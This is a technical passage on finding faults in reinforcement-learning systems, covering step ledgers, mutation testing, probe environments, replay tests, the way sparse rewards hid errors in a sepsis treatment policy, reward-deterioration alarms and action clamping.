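A policy learns from the results of its actions, so it can learn to compensate for a consistent fault. Suppose the simulation software reverses the sign of every command to the waist joint from the earlier example. If the policy outputs 0.3 when the robot holds a bag in its left hand, the trunk leans left and the robot falls. If the policy outputs -0.3, the trunk leans right and the reward is good. After enough training, the policy outputs -0.3 whenever the robot should lean right. Because the joint is symmetrical, the learning curve looks the same as it would without the fault. The problem appears only when someone installs the policy on a robot whose software has the correct sign.

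A rare fault has a different effect. One wrong value slightly changes the network's weights or the robot's movement, which changes the next action, and so the data for all later training. The run ends with a different policy, but usually not a worse one. It is much like starting again with a new seed. The figures from Gou and Lu support this:

| Task | Median change in final return after one wrong value | Standard deviation between seeds |
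|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The variation between seeds also limits how small a loss the seed-spread check can detect. On Hopper, three standard deviations are 777 points, so a policy could lose 700 points to a fault and still pass. Averaging over more runs makes smaller losses detectable, but the improvement is slow. With 100 faulty and 100 fault-free runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages would still be about 37 points.

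For the same reason, the faults may still have harmed the 723 policies, but any harm to a single policy was too small to stand out from the differences between seeds. With three runs per combination, a small but consistent loss would have been hard to see.

### Good policies with false records

Even when the policies were good, the record of their training was often wrong. In 888 of the 900 runs, the final weights differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed. Faults in rewards or in the log also changed the trainer's reported returns. If a researcher compares two training methods and the log drops the first reward of each episode for only one of them, the error will look like a difference between the methods. An engineer investigating a robot's fall has a similar problem if the log contains actions that never reached the motors.

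The mild effect on the policies may not carry over to other settings. All four tasks have dense rewards, so nearly every step gives some information about how well the policy is doing, and one lost reward matters little. The experiment used only one training algorithm, and the observations were short lists of numbers rather than camera images. Gou and Lu caution that the finding may not hold for sparse rewards, long tasks, real robots or algorithms with a replay buffer. A replay buffer stores past experience that the trainer learns from repeatedly, so a wrong value in it can affect training many times.

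The clean test also measured only how a fault during training affects the finished policy. A fault that first appears after deployment could be much worse, because the policy has had no chance to adapt to it.

### What the step ledger adds

Gou and Lu kept a step ledger during runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher. The ledger detected the fault in all 585 runs that had one at the boundary, and identified the first wrong value and its field. It raised no false alarms in the other 81 runs. On Pendulum, keeping the two records added a median of 3% to the training time.

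The detection rate is perfect by definition, because a boundary fault is a mismatch between the two sides. The experiment was needed to show that comparing the records works in practice and adds little overhead. The comparison also detected all 21 faults between a laptop and a workstation, each from a single wrong value, and found no difference in a fault-free run.

A byte-for-byte comparison did not work between the two machines. Their versions of MuJoCo, the physics simulator, gave results that differed by about 10⁻¹⁵ at the first step, and even the fault-free run ended with different weights. On one machine, the comparison missed 12 Hopper runs in which the fault had altered the last observation of an episode. Stable-Baselines3 does not use that observation when an episode ends in a fall, so the fault did not affect training. Another training program might have learned from the wrong value.

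The ledger also cannot detect faults inside the simulator, beyond the point where it records. If engineers can reach a robot only through the manufacturer's software, they can record no closer to the motors than that software allows. The ledger did not detect the log faults either, because the values that crossed the boundary were correct, but the episode record did. The two records took up about 150 megabytes per run on Hopper, and Gou and Lu compared them only after training had ended.

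### Searching the training program for mistakes

A ledger compares two copies of the same number, so it can't reveal a mistake in the learning algorithm. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues collected such mistakes from 761 forum posts and bug reports. They discarded general programming errors and problems common to all neural networks, which left 27 faults, and sorted these into 11 types. The types include failing to detect the end of an episode, updating the wrong network, and never exploring, so that the policy keeps repeating the actions it already rates highest.

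Few of these faults stop the program. In nine of the eleven real cases that Nikanjam and colleagues used as models for their tests, the symptom was poor performance or unstable learning. Of the 19 practitioners they surveyed, 63% had encountered missing exploration and considered it both serious and hard to fix. One practitioner complained that performance can vary greatly between random seeds, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a bug or from chance.

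Their tool, DRLinter, looks for the 11 types in the source code without running it. It converts the program into a graph, with nodes for parts such as the environment, the network and the exploration rule, and searches for patterns that indicate a fault. For example, one rule detects a program that sets up an environment but never advances it by a step. DRLinter found the faults in all 15 programs that the researchers had broken on purpose. In six real programs, it found 75% of the known faults and raised no false alarms, but six is a small sample. The tool also supports only one algorithm, DQN, written with particular libraries. Examining source code will not find an observation that arrives late because of a network delay, or a settings file that another program has corrupted.

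RLExplorer, a later tool from some of the same researchers, monitors the training run instead. It raises a warning if, for instance, the policy keeps repeating one action or its choices suddenly become much less random. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) report that it diagnosed 83% of the faults in 11 real faulty programs, and that 15 developers found 3.6 times as many faults with it as by hand. Its warnings mostly depend on signs of abnormal learning, so the policies that learned well from outdated observations on Pendulum would probably have triggered few of them.

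### Mutation testing

An engineer can use mutation testing to find out which faults a test detects before trusting it. This means planting faults in a program and running the test on each faulty version, called a mutant. Gou and Lu's experiment is an example, and it builds on *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023).

Tambon and colleagues planted 11 kinds of fault in programs for two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a small spacecraft (LunarLander). They trained 20 policies for each combination of task, algorithm and fault. One test paired each faulty policy with a healthy one and counted the fault as detected if the faulty policy's average return was less than 90% of the healthy policy's. The result often depended on the pair. When the fault was random noise in the rewards and the training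 algorithm was A2C, only 25% of the CartPole pairs revealed it. A statistical test on all 40 policies detected the fault, so part of the remedy is to train more than one policy.

One planted fault made the environment return the previous step's observation and reward at every step. With PPO, neither the comparison of pairs nor either of two statistical tests detected the fault on CartPole or LunarLander, but with DQN, 90% of the pairs revealed it on both tasks. An algorithm that tolerates outdated data makes the fault hard to detect, while a different algorithm with the same fault may fail visibly. This matters for interpreting the Pendulum results, which also came from PPO.

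CartPole also has a maximum score of 500, and all 20 healthy PPO policies reached it. A fault can make such a policy less robust without changing its score. Tambon and colleagues therefore tested the policies with different cart and pole weights. Their statistical test on returns did not detect noisy rewards under PPO in the original task, but it did detect them in three of the four versions they tried.

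In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) measured how much a test's difficulty matters. They examined 2,787 posts and code changes and built their mutants from mistakes that developers make with existing libraries, such as a poor discount factor or too little training. For each mutant, they trained ten pairs of policies, each with one healthy and one faulty policy trained from the same seed, and compared how often the two succeeded.

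The researchers compared an easy test set with a hard one. For the easy set, they generated 200 random starting positions and kept the 50 in which the healthy policy stayed furthest from failure. For the hard set, a second network learned from the training records which positions were likely to cause failures, and selected 100 of those. The table shows the average share of faulty policies that each set detected, leaving out mutants that were trivially easy to detect or that even the starting positions from training did not reveal. SAC and TQC are two other training algorithms.

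| Task and algorithm | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Simulated humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Simulated humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% |

A good score on easy starting positions is therefore weak evidence that training went well. The humanoid result is the most worrying for robotics, because even the hard tests missed more than 80% of the faulty policies. On CartPole with PPO, Thomas and colleagues had to discard most of the mutants because replaying the training positions revealed only 10% of them. The altered settings apparently made too little difference to such an easy task.

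### Probe environments with known answers

On a real task nobody knows the correct return, so a mediocre score may come from a bug or from a difficult problem. A probe environment avoids this ambiguity, because it is so simple that a person can work out the right answer on paper. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the guide to a software library, describes a series in which each probe adds one difficulty:

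1. There is one observation and the reward is always 1, so the critic should learn a value of 1. A different answer indicates an error in the way the program trains the critic.
2. The reward depends on the observation. If the critic passed the first probe but fails here, it is not learning properly from its input.
3. The reward arrives later, so discounting matters. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes one step later should have a value of 0.99.
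4. The observation stays the same, but the reward depends on the action. A failure indicates a problem in how the program updates the policy.
5. The best action depends on the observation, so policy and critic have to work together.

In AgileRL's examples, each single-agent probe takes 1,000 to 5,000 learning steps, and some versions cover continuous actions such as joint commands. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* likewise recommends small problems with known best returns and says they will expose extreme bugs. It also advises watching the policy act, which can reveal problems that a learning curve does not.

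A probe normally replaces the simulator or robot, so it also bypasses the software that connects the policy to it. An engineer can send a probe through that software instead. Suppose the observation is a random 0 or 1 at every step, and the reward is 1 if the action matches it. A policy that receives the current observation can earn 1 per step. If the software delivers the previous observation, the policy can only guess and averages 0.5. On Pendulum, the same fault was hard to detect because each observation closely resembles the one before it.

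But a probe that trains a policy will miss a consistent reversal. If the connecting software swaps 0 and 1 in every action, the policy will learn the opposite rule and get the full reward. Finding this fault requires a fixed policy, such as a two-line program that always returns the observation as its action. The swap lowers that program's score from 1 to 0.

### Comparing two programs on the same input

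When nobody knows the right answer, engineers can use differential testing, in which they give two programs the same input and investigate any difference in their outputs. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to five implementations of PPO, trained on 56 games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%.

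The researchers traced such differences to details in the code. DQN's network, for instance, takes several consecutive frames as input, and in a smaller study they found that when too few exist at the start of a game, one library duplicates frames while another fills the gap with zeros. Either version looks normal when it runs alone. Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of one algorithm and got the opposite result for two of the three conclusions they tested.

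Comparing scores in this way takes a lot of computing. The study used about 10,000 hours on graphics processors because each implementation needed many training runs to give a reliable average. We also can't tell from a disagreement between two programs which one is wrong.

### Replaying recorded inputs through the deployed code

Once a policy has finished training, an engineer can make a comparison that takes less work. The engineer records the observations, raw action and final motor command at each step of a successful run in simulation. With the motors disconnected, the engineer then feeds the same observations to the robot's software, and a program compares the resulting commands with the recorded ones. This comparison doesn't use a score, so variation between seeds doesn't affect it.

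Comparing the robot software's values with the recording at several points shows where they first differ. For the waist joint, the recording might contain an observation with a heavy bag in the left hand, a raw action of 0.3 and a target angle of 0.15 radians. If the software produces the same raw action but a target of -0.15, it reverses a sign after the network. If the raw action already differs, the fault lies in the network file or in how the software prepares the observation, for example by putting joints or quaternion components in the wrong order.

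Gou and Lu describe their step ledger as an application of a similar check in commercial machine learning, which compares the data a model had in training with the data it receives in service. A replay test needs some tolerance because different processors round differently. Rounding differences can grow in training, where each action affects the next observation, but they can't build up in a replay, where every observation comes from the recording. A tolerance of 0.0001 would normally allow for rounding and still detect the reversed waist command, which is wrong by 0.3 radians.

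If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, both programs have to use its average action or the same random numbers. If a policy has a memory of earlier steps, the observations must arrive in their original order.

The comparison should also extend as far along the chain as possible. The dancing humanoid's corrupted files contained the correct network, so comparing actions would have found no difference, but comparing the motor gains or the resulting torques would have revealed the problem.

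A replay test cannot detect a fault that was already present when the engineer made the recording, or a sensor that fails later. It also misses delays unless it replays the observations at their original timing. Like the step ledger, it cannot reveal a bad decision by the policy.

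## Why do delayed and sparse rewards hide errors?

The tasks in which Gou and Lu inserted faults give a reward at nearly every step. In many other tasks, the only score that matters comes at the end, such as whether a bulb lights up, a program wins a game of Go, or a patient survives. A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step, and a *delayed reward* arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. A single score at the end of an episode is both. It hides errors because it comes late, does not identify the action at fault, and provides very little information per episode.

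### The score comes late

Suppose a hospital uses a treatment policy on five new patients a week and judges the policy by how many are alive after 90 days. By the time the doctors know the first patient's result, they will have treated about 64 patients.

Measuring outcomes earlier shortens the delay before the reward but changes what the score measures. In *MEDR*, a study of reward design for intensive care, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) count only deaths before the patient leaves the unit, arguing that a policy is accountable only for outcomes within its control. But a policy that stabilises patients for a few days while damaging their kidneys could score well, because deaths after they leave the unit would not count.

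Delay also slows the critic. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the update rule of Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

After each step, the rule moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the move. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the only reward follows the last one, and all estimates start at zero. Even if every episode succeeds along the same path, the first episode changes only the estimate for step 20, and the second also changes the one for step 19. The estimate for the first action cannot change before the twentieth episode, so until then a bad first action has the same estimated value as a good one. Many algorithms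 shorten this period by passing rewards back over several steps at once.

### The score does not identify the wrong action

The *credit assignment problem* is working out how much each past action contributed to a result. The table shows what the log of a 20-step episode would contain under a reward that scores every action and under one that scores only the outcome.

| Episode | Reward at every step | Reward only at the end |
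|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 1 at all 20 steps | 19 zeros, then 1 |
| Fatal mistake at step 7 | 0 at step 7, 1 elsewhere | 20 zeros |
| Fatal mistake at step 15 | 0 at step 15, 1 elsewhere | 20 zeros |

In the right-hand column, the last two episodes are identical.

Chance makes the problem harder. Suppose the right action at step 7 leads to success 90% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time. Of 100 episodes with the wrong action, 80 still succeed, and about half of the 20 failures would have happened with the right action too. A training algorithm that credits each action with the return that followed will give the wrong action full credit in those 80 episodes. Xu and colleagues call the result "superstitious learning". In intensive care, for example, a robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very ill one may die despite the best care.

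Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that zero rewards are not the real obstacle to finding a mistake. If the simulator adds 1 to every reward, the rewards are no longer sparse, but every 20-step episode scores 20 points more and the mistake is just as hard to find. (This assumes episodes of fixed length. Otherwise the extra points would favour policies that make episodes last longer.) A reward for getting closer to the goal also removes the zeros, but it helps because it depends on what the policy just did.

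### Each episode adds little information

Arumugam and colleagues propose to measure how much the choice of action reveals about the return:

I(A; Z | S) = average of D( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) )

Here p(Z | s) is the distribution of returns from a state, p(Z | s, a) is the distribution once the action is known, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. They call a task information-sparse if the formula's value is close to zero for every policy that training might start from. A result that is either success or failure can carry at most one bit. If a policy chooses the right and wrong actions at step 7 equally often, with success rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 0.014 bits per episode.

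The same shortage affects anyone who tests a finished policy by counting successes. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of trials needed to detect a rise in a known failure rate:

N ≥ [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The known failure rate is p₀, and p₁ is the higher rate that the test should detect. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm in one out of twenty tests of a healthy policy. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise in the failure rate. It is 0.842 for 80% power.

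If a policy normally succeeds 90% of the time and the success rate falls to 80%, then p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.2. The calculation is

[(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

Smaller falls take far more episodes, because the difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator:

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 252 |
| 89% | 5,730 |

These figures are somewhat low. A correction that NIST recommends for counting whole failures raises the first two to 79 and 272. The formula also assumes that the 90% is known exactly. If an engineer has to measure it by comparing an old version of the policy with a new one, they need about 157 episodes of each to detect the fall to 80%. To find out which of 20 actions is responsible by correcting one at a time and rerunning the episodes, they would need about 3,300 episodes.

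These numbers are small for a fast simulator but large for a real machine. Each version of Shehata's dancing humanoid had fewer than ten graded trials. Even with ten trials and a normal success rate of 90%, a test at the 5% significance level would raise an alarm only after four failures. If the policy's success rate had fallen to 80%, the test would detect the drop only 12% of the time.

Trials with people are even scarcer. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical challenges, lists limited interaction as one of two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice, because experiments can harm people, burden them or make them stop taking part. At the hospital with five patients a week, getting 252 results would mean enrolling patients for about 50 weeks and waiting another 13 for the last results.

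Sparse rewards provide so little information during training that a fault can look like a hard task. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO, an algorithm often used for language models, to train a model to produce a sequence of 7 to 10 symbols. The model earned a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. Without a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far, the model still got 66.6% of sequences wrong at length 7 and learned almost nothing beyond length 8. An engineer who saw only a flat learning curve could not tell whether the penalty was missing, the reward was disconnected, or the sequence was too long.

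### A treatment policy for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids, and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis to study whether hospital records can be used to judge how good a learned treatment policy is. All three effects of a late, single score appear in sepsis treatment.

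The records covered 19,275 intensive-care patients, with 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results. Every four hours, the policy chose one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible choices. The lowest level was no treatment, and the others were quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. A patient's record contained up to 20 decisions, and 13 on average. The reward was zero until the last decision, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not. All 25 choices were ordinary treatments, so every one would have passed a check of type, shape or range.

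The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, those with a very high SOFA score, which measures organ failure. This makes little clinical sense. The policies learned it from records in which doctors had given nearly all of these patients aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway because they were so ill. The data therefore linked aggressive treatment with death, and contained almost no examples of what happens to such patients without aggressive treatment.

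A hypothetical example shows how this produces a bad recommendation. If 60% of the sickest patients die after high doses, and the final reward is +100 for survival and -100 for death, the average score for high doses is -20. The records don't show what happens when patients this sick go untreated, so the critic has to extrapolate, perhaps from mild cases that recovered without treatment. If it estimates a score of 0, withholding treatment looks better than giving high doses. In a simulator, the policy would try withholding treatment, the simulated patients would die, and the estimate would fall. Training on fixed records provides no such correction. Riachi and colleagues cite later work which found that critics trained on fixed records often overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

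The recommendations were also unstable. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted each patient's condition into one of 100 groups, using a program that starts from a random grouping. They then repeated the process four times. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% with 200 groups. Picking among the 25 choices at random would give 4%. Many of the recommendations evidently depended on the random starting grouping, although each looked like a normal prescription.

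### Why the estimates did not expose the error

Nobody could ethically try such a policy on patients just to see how many survived. Researchers instead estimate its score from existing records, often by *importance sampling*. This method gives each past patient a weight,

w = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy chooses the treatment given) / (probability that the doctors chose it)

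and then averages the patients' scores with these weights. The sepsis policy always recommended a single choice. Whenever a doctor had chosen something else, the factor for that step was zero, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Only patients whose doctors had followed the policy's recommendation at every step counted.

Few patients had doctors who made every choice the policy would have made. If the policy and the doctors agreed on 70% of choices, independently at each step, they would agree on all 13 steps about 1% of the time. In the test set of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 had a weight above zero, far below the 69 needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Those patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always made the doctors' most common choice did little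 better, with 167 matches.

Rewarding only survival at the end made the policy harder to evaluate, because a patient's record provided evidence only if its entire sequence of treatments matched the policy's. In diabetes, a policy can earn a reward for every period in which blood sugar stays in range, so a record that matches for only a few steps still provides some evidence.

One of the estimates even ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, although this is the kind of error the method should have exposed. The patients whose care matched this policy had needed neither fluids nor vasopressors, so they were less ill and more of them survived.

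Gottesman and colleagues tried four versions of importance sampling. Two gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of -100 to 100, which a range check would catch. The other two gave plausible values. One of these, which also used a predictive model of the patients, suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors, but the version without such a model showed no advantage.

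The predictive model on its own greatly overestimated the learned policy's performance. With a discount factor of 0.95 per interval, the final reward shrinks to 51% of its size over 13 intervals. The doctors lost 21% of their patients, so their score should be about 0.51 × (79 − 21) = 30. If nobody had died, it would be about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was around 70, which would require saving every patient and also greatly shortening their stays.

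A simpler method, common at the time, plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the two doses matched. This seemed to support the policy, but policies that chose doses at random or never treated anyone produced similar curves. Most of the possible recommendations were tiny compared with the largest doses, so for most patients the difference was close to the dose they had received. Mortality rose with that dose because sicker patients receive more and die more often.

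People who knew the disease found the error, which the scores did not reveal, by examining the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to report how many patients an estimate actually depends on, to stay close to treatments that doctors have tried, and to involve clinicians at every stage.

### An alarm that uses the rewards within an episode

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, a monitor can raise an alarm before the episode ends. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) describes a test for trained policies. It needs a set of reference episodes from when the policy worked well, but no knowledge of the policy or the task.

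An average of all rewards is a poor alarm because some steps are much noisier than others and because neighbouring rewards tend to rise and fall together. The reference episodes make it possible to estimate both effects, in the form of a covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of the reward at each step, and its other entries record how the rewards at two different steps vary together. The test calculates

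s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where X is the list of rewards and 1 is a list of ones. It raises an alarm if s falls below a threshold.

If rewards at different steps are uncorrelated, this formula divides each reward by its variance, so steady steps count for more than noisy ones. In a two-step episode with reward variances of 1 and 100, a fault that lowers both rewards by 1 lowers their plain sum by 2. The sum's standard deviation is about 10, so this is a fall of only 0.2 standard deviations. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the sum falls by 1.01 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the fall is about one standard deviation. The weighted test is about five times as sensitive and needs about one twenty-fifth as many episodes. When rewards are correlated, the inverse matrix also accounts for noise that several steps share.

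Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same rate of false alarms detects more faults, provided the rewards follow a normal distribution and the fault lowers all of them equally. Without the normal distribution, the test is still at least as powerful as the plain average when it covers many episodes. They express the advantage as

G² = (1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ 1) / T²

where T is the number of steps. In the two-step example, G² is 25.5.

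For an unfinished episode, the test uses the part of Σ that covers the steps so far. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one 64% of the time. To limit false alarms, a program draws whole episodes at random from the reference set, runs the complete monitoring procedure on them, and sets the threshold so that only 5% of these fault-free runs trigger an alarm.

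The experiments used Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated person who has to walk without falling:

| Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Tests per episode | Episodes monitored per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 20 | 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 50 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 10 | 30 |

Greenberg and Mannor monitored 100 runs for each change to a task. The new tests detected every increase in control cost (the penalty for using force) in all three tasks and every case of added noise on Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain average, a cumulative-sum alarm and Hotelling's test (a standard test for shifts in several averages at once) mostly missed these changes. On Pendulum, the plain average missed even a tripling of the control cost.

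Smaller changes took longer to detect. On HalfCheetah, the five most recent episodes were enough to detect a 30% rise in control cost quickly, but detecting a 10% rise required the last 50. Even a few episodes contain hundreds or thousands of commands, so the test can limit the damage from a lasting fault but is unlikely to catch a single wrong command. A higher control cost is a convenient test case because it changes the reward without changing how the robot moves. Faults such as heavier limbs or stronger gravity are more realistic, and some of them lower the reward only in parts of the episode.

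In HalfCheetah, where rewards are noisier late in the episode, a plain average can also perform worse with more data. For some changes, it did better with the first 100 steps than with one complete episode, or even ten.

The weighting can backfire. When the researchers lengthened the pendulum's pole, some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted test did poorly. A shorter pole had the opposite effect on the rewards, and the test raised alarms even though the average reward had gone up. Combining the weighted test with the plain average and Hotelling's test gave reasonable results in every case.

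If the only reward is a single number at the end of the episode, almost all of these advantages disappear. The earlier rewards are always zero, so their variance is zero and the matrix Σ has no inverse. Leaving out those steps reduces each episode to one number, so G² is exactly 1, the weighted test is the same as the plain average, and no alarm can come before the episode ends. Detecting a fall in a policy's success rate from its normal 90% to 80% again takes about 69 episodes.

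Like a replay test, the weighted test misses any fault already present when the engineer made the reference recordings. It also requires measuring the reward after deployment, which is easy in a simulator but may require extra sensors on a robot. However, the same test works on any signal that repeats from episode to episode.

### Are intermediate rewards the answer?

One remedy is to add rewards during the episode. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the survival-only reward as a widely used baseline and lists two alternatives. One combines the SOFA score with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and the other uses NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. With such rewards, a patient's decline can affect the reward within hours.

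But the new reward can itself be wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that a reward of 1 whenever blood pressure lies between 70 and 80 encourages any treatment that raises blood pressure directly, whether or not the patient benefits. Riachi and colleagues note that if a policy also decides which blood tests to order and loses points for bad results, it may learn not to order tests. An alarm based on that reward would then fail to go off as an infection got worse.

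Intermediate rewards did not prevent the under-treatment of severe sepsis either. Riachi and colleagues report that an earlier policy, trained with penalties for high and rising SOFA scores, also recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. The main cause was probably that the records lacked untreated severe cases, a gap that changing the reward cannot fill. The survival-only reward did make the error harder to detect.

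*Potential-based shaping* is a safer way to add rewards. The designer chooses a function Φ that rates each state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is a patient's estimated chance of survival. A treatment after which the estimate drops from 0.7 to 0.6 immediately earns -0.1. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, the total is minus the rating of the starting state, which no action can change. The best policy therefore stays the same even if Φ is inaccurate, though a bad Φ can still slow learning or trigger false alarms.

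Many medical rewards do not have this form. Riachi and colleagues discuss one that uses a predicted risk of death. The prediction is based on data from patients treated by their doctors, so it may not hold for patients treated under a different policy.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues compared several rewards using records from 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 patients on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. In their own method, a language model writes a reward based on changes in the patient's condition, with a penalty for each intervention. The table shows estimated scores for the resulting policies, where higher is better.

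| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the doctors' own treatment) | -54.5 | -56.9 | -87.6 |
| Survival only | -45.3 | -31.1 | -35.0 |
| Intermediate only | -13.1 | -25.0 | -39.0 |
| Survival and intermediate | -17.7 | -24.3 | -35.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' method, with GPT-4 | -12.4 | -19.0 | -34.7 |

Intermediate rewards clearly led to different policies in the first two tasks, but in dialysis the estimates are too uncertain to separate the rewards. The scores don't show whether more patients would survive, because they use a form of importance sampling to estimate a reward written by another language model. Policies trained on intermediate rewards may score higher simply because that reward resembles theirs. The doctors came last in all three tasks, which should make readers cautious, given how the sepsis estimates of 2018 went wrong.

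The study is more convincing where it compares the rewards with actual deaths. If an intermediate reward is a good guide, patients who collect more of it should die less often. Xu and colleagues found that this relationship was weak for the existing intermediate rewards. They therefore left survival, which is a slow and sparse outcome, out of the training reward and used it as an independent check on which candidate rewards were good.

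Simulated patients avoid the need for importance sampling, because a policy can treat as many of them as the test requires. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of simulated patients from hospital records by combining simple physiological equations with neural networks. For sepsis, the reward depends on an approximation of the SOFA score and includes a penalty for vasopressor use. The benchmark reports lactate separately, as a measure of safety, so a better SOFA score cannot offset dangerous lactate levels. But each simulated patient is trained on the records of one real patient. If doctors treated that patient aggressively throughout, the simulator has to extrapolate to predict what would have happened without treatment, and a policy that wrongly withholds treatment could still score well.

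## Does clamping an action hide an error or expose it?

When a reward arrives too late to reveal an error, an engineer can examine the actions. Most control software already compares every action with fixed limits so that it can clamp those that exceed them. Clamping reduces the damage an extreme command can do, but it also removes the clearest evidence of the error, the out-of-range value, unless the software records the action before clamping it.

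### What a clamp keeps and what it discards

For limits of -1 and 1, a clamp computes

applied action = max(-1, min(1, raw action))

Clamping at an upper limit of 1 turns raw actions of 1.4, 3 and 3,000 into 1, so an applied action of 1 shows only that the raw action was at least 1.

Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) point out in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* that one can also treat the clamp as part of the machine. On this view, a raw action of 3 is another way to command a full lean, and the clamp has corrected nothing. Training software often works this way. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* that Stable-Baselines3 clamps only the copy of the action that it sends to the environment and stores the raw one. The stored data therefore record how far each action exceeded the limits, but not what the environment received.

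Suppose the waist joint needs a command of 0.3, and the previous command was 0.25. The table shows what the records would contain under each of three faults. A fault in the observation or the policy takes effect before the software records the raw action, while a fault in the code that runs between recording and clamping takes effect afterward.

| Fault | Raw → applied, if the fault comes before the raw record | Raw → applied, if it comes after |
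|---|---|---|
| Command ten times too large | 3 → 1 | 0.3 → 1 |
| Reversed sign | -0.3 → -0.3 | 0.3 → -0.3 |
| Previous step's command | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.3 → 0.25 |

The applied record looks normal in all six cases, because 1, -0.3 and 0.25 are all permitted commands. If the fault comes before the raw record, only the scaling error is visible there, as a 3 that any range check would reject. If the fault comes after the raw record, a program can detect all three errors by clamping the recorded raw action again and comparing the result with the applied action, since clamping should leave a raw action of 0.3 unchanged.

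The clamp limits the harm from the scaling error. Without it, the target would be a lean of 1.5 radians (86 degrees), and the initial torque on an upright trunk would be 90 newton-metres. The clamp reduces these to 0.5 radians and 30 newton-metres, but the correct command would produce only 9 newton-metres. If the fault persists, every correct command above 0.1 becomes a full lean to the right, and every one below -0.1 becomes a full lean to the left.

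Clamping can also remove evidence of a stale command. A network that reads noisy sensors rarely outputs the same 32-bit number twice, so a repeated value in the raw record is suspicious. But if the upper limit is 1, raw actions of 1.31 and 1.27 both appear as 1 in the applied record, just as they would if the software had delivered the first action again.

### Several clamps in a row

A command may pass through clamps in several places:

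- The network's output layer often ends in the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1.
- The training library may clamp the action before sending it to the environment.
- The simulator may have its own limits for each motor.
- On a real robot, the motor driver clamps the torque, and its firmware may add further limits.

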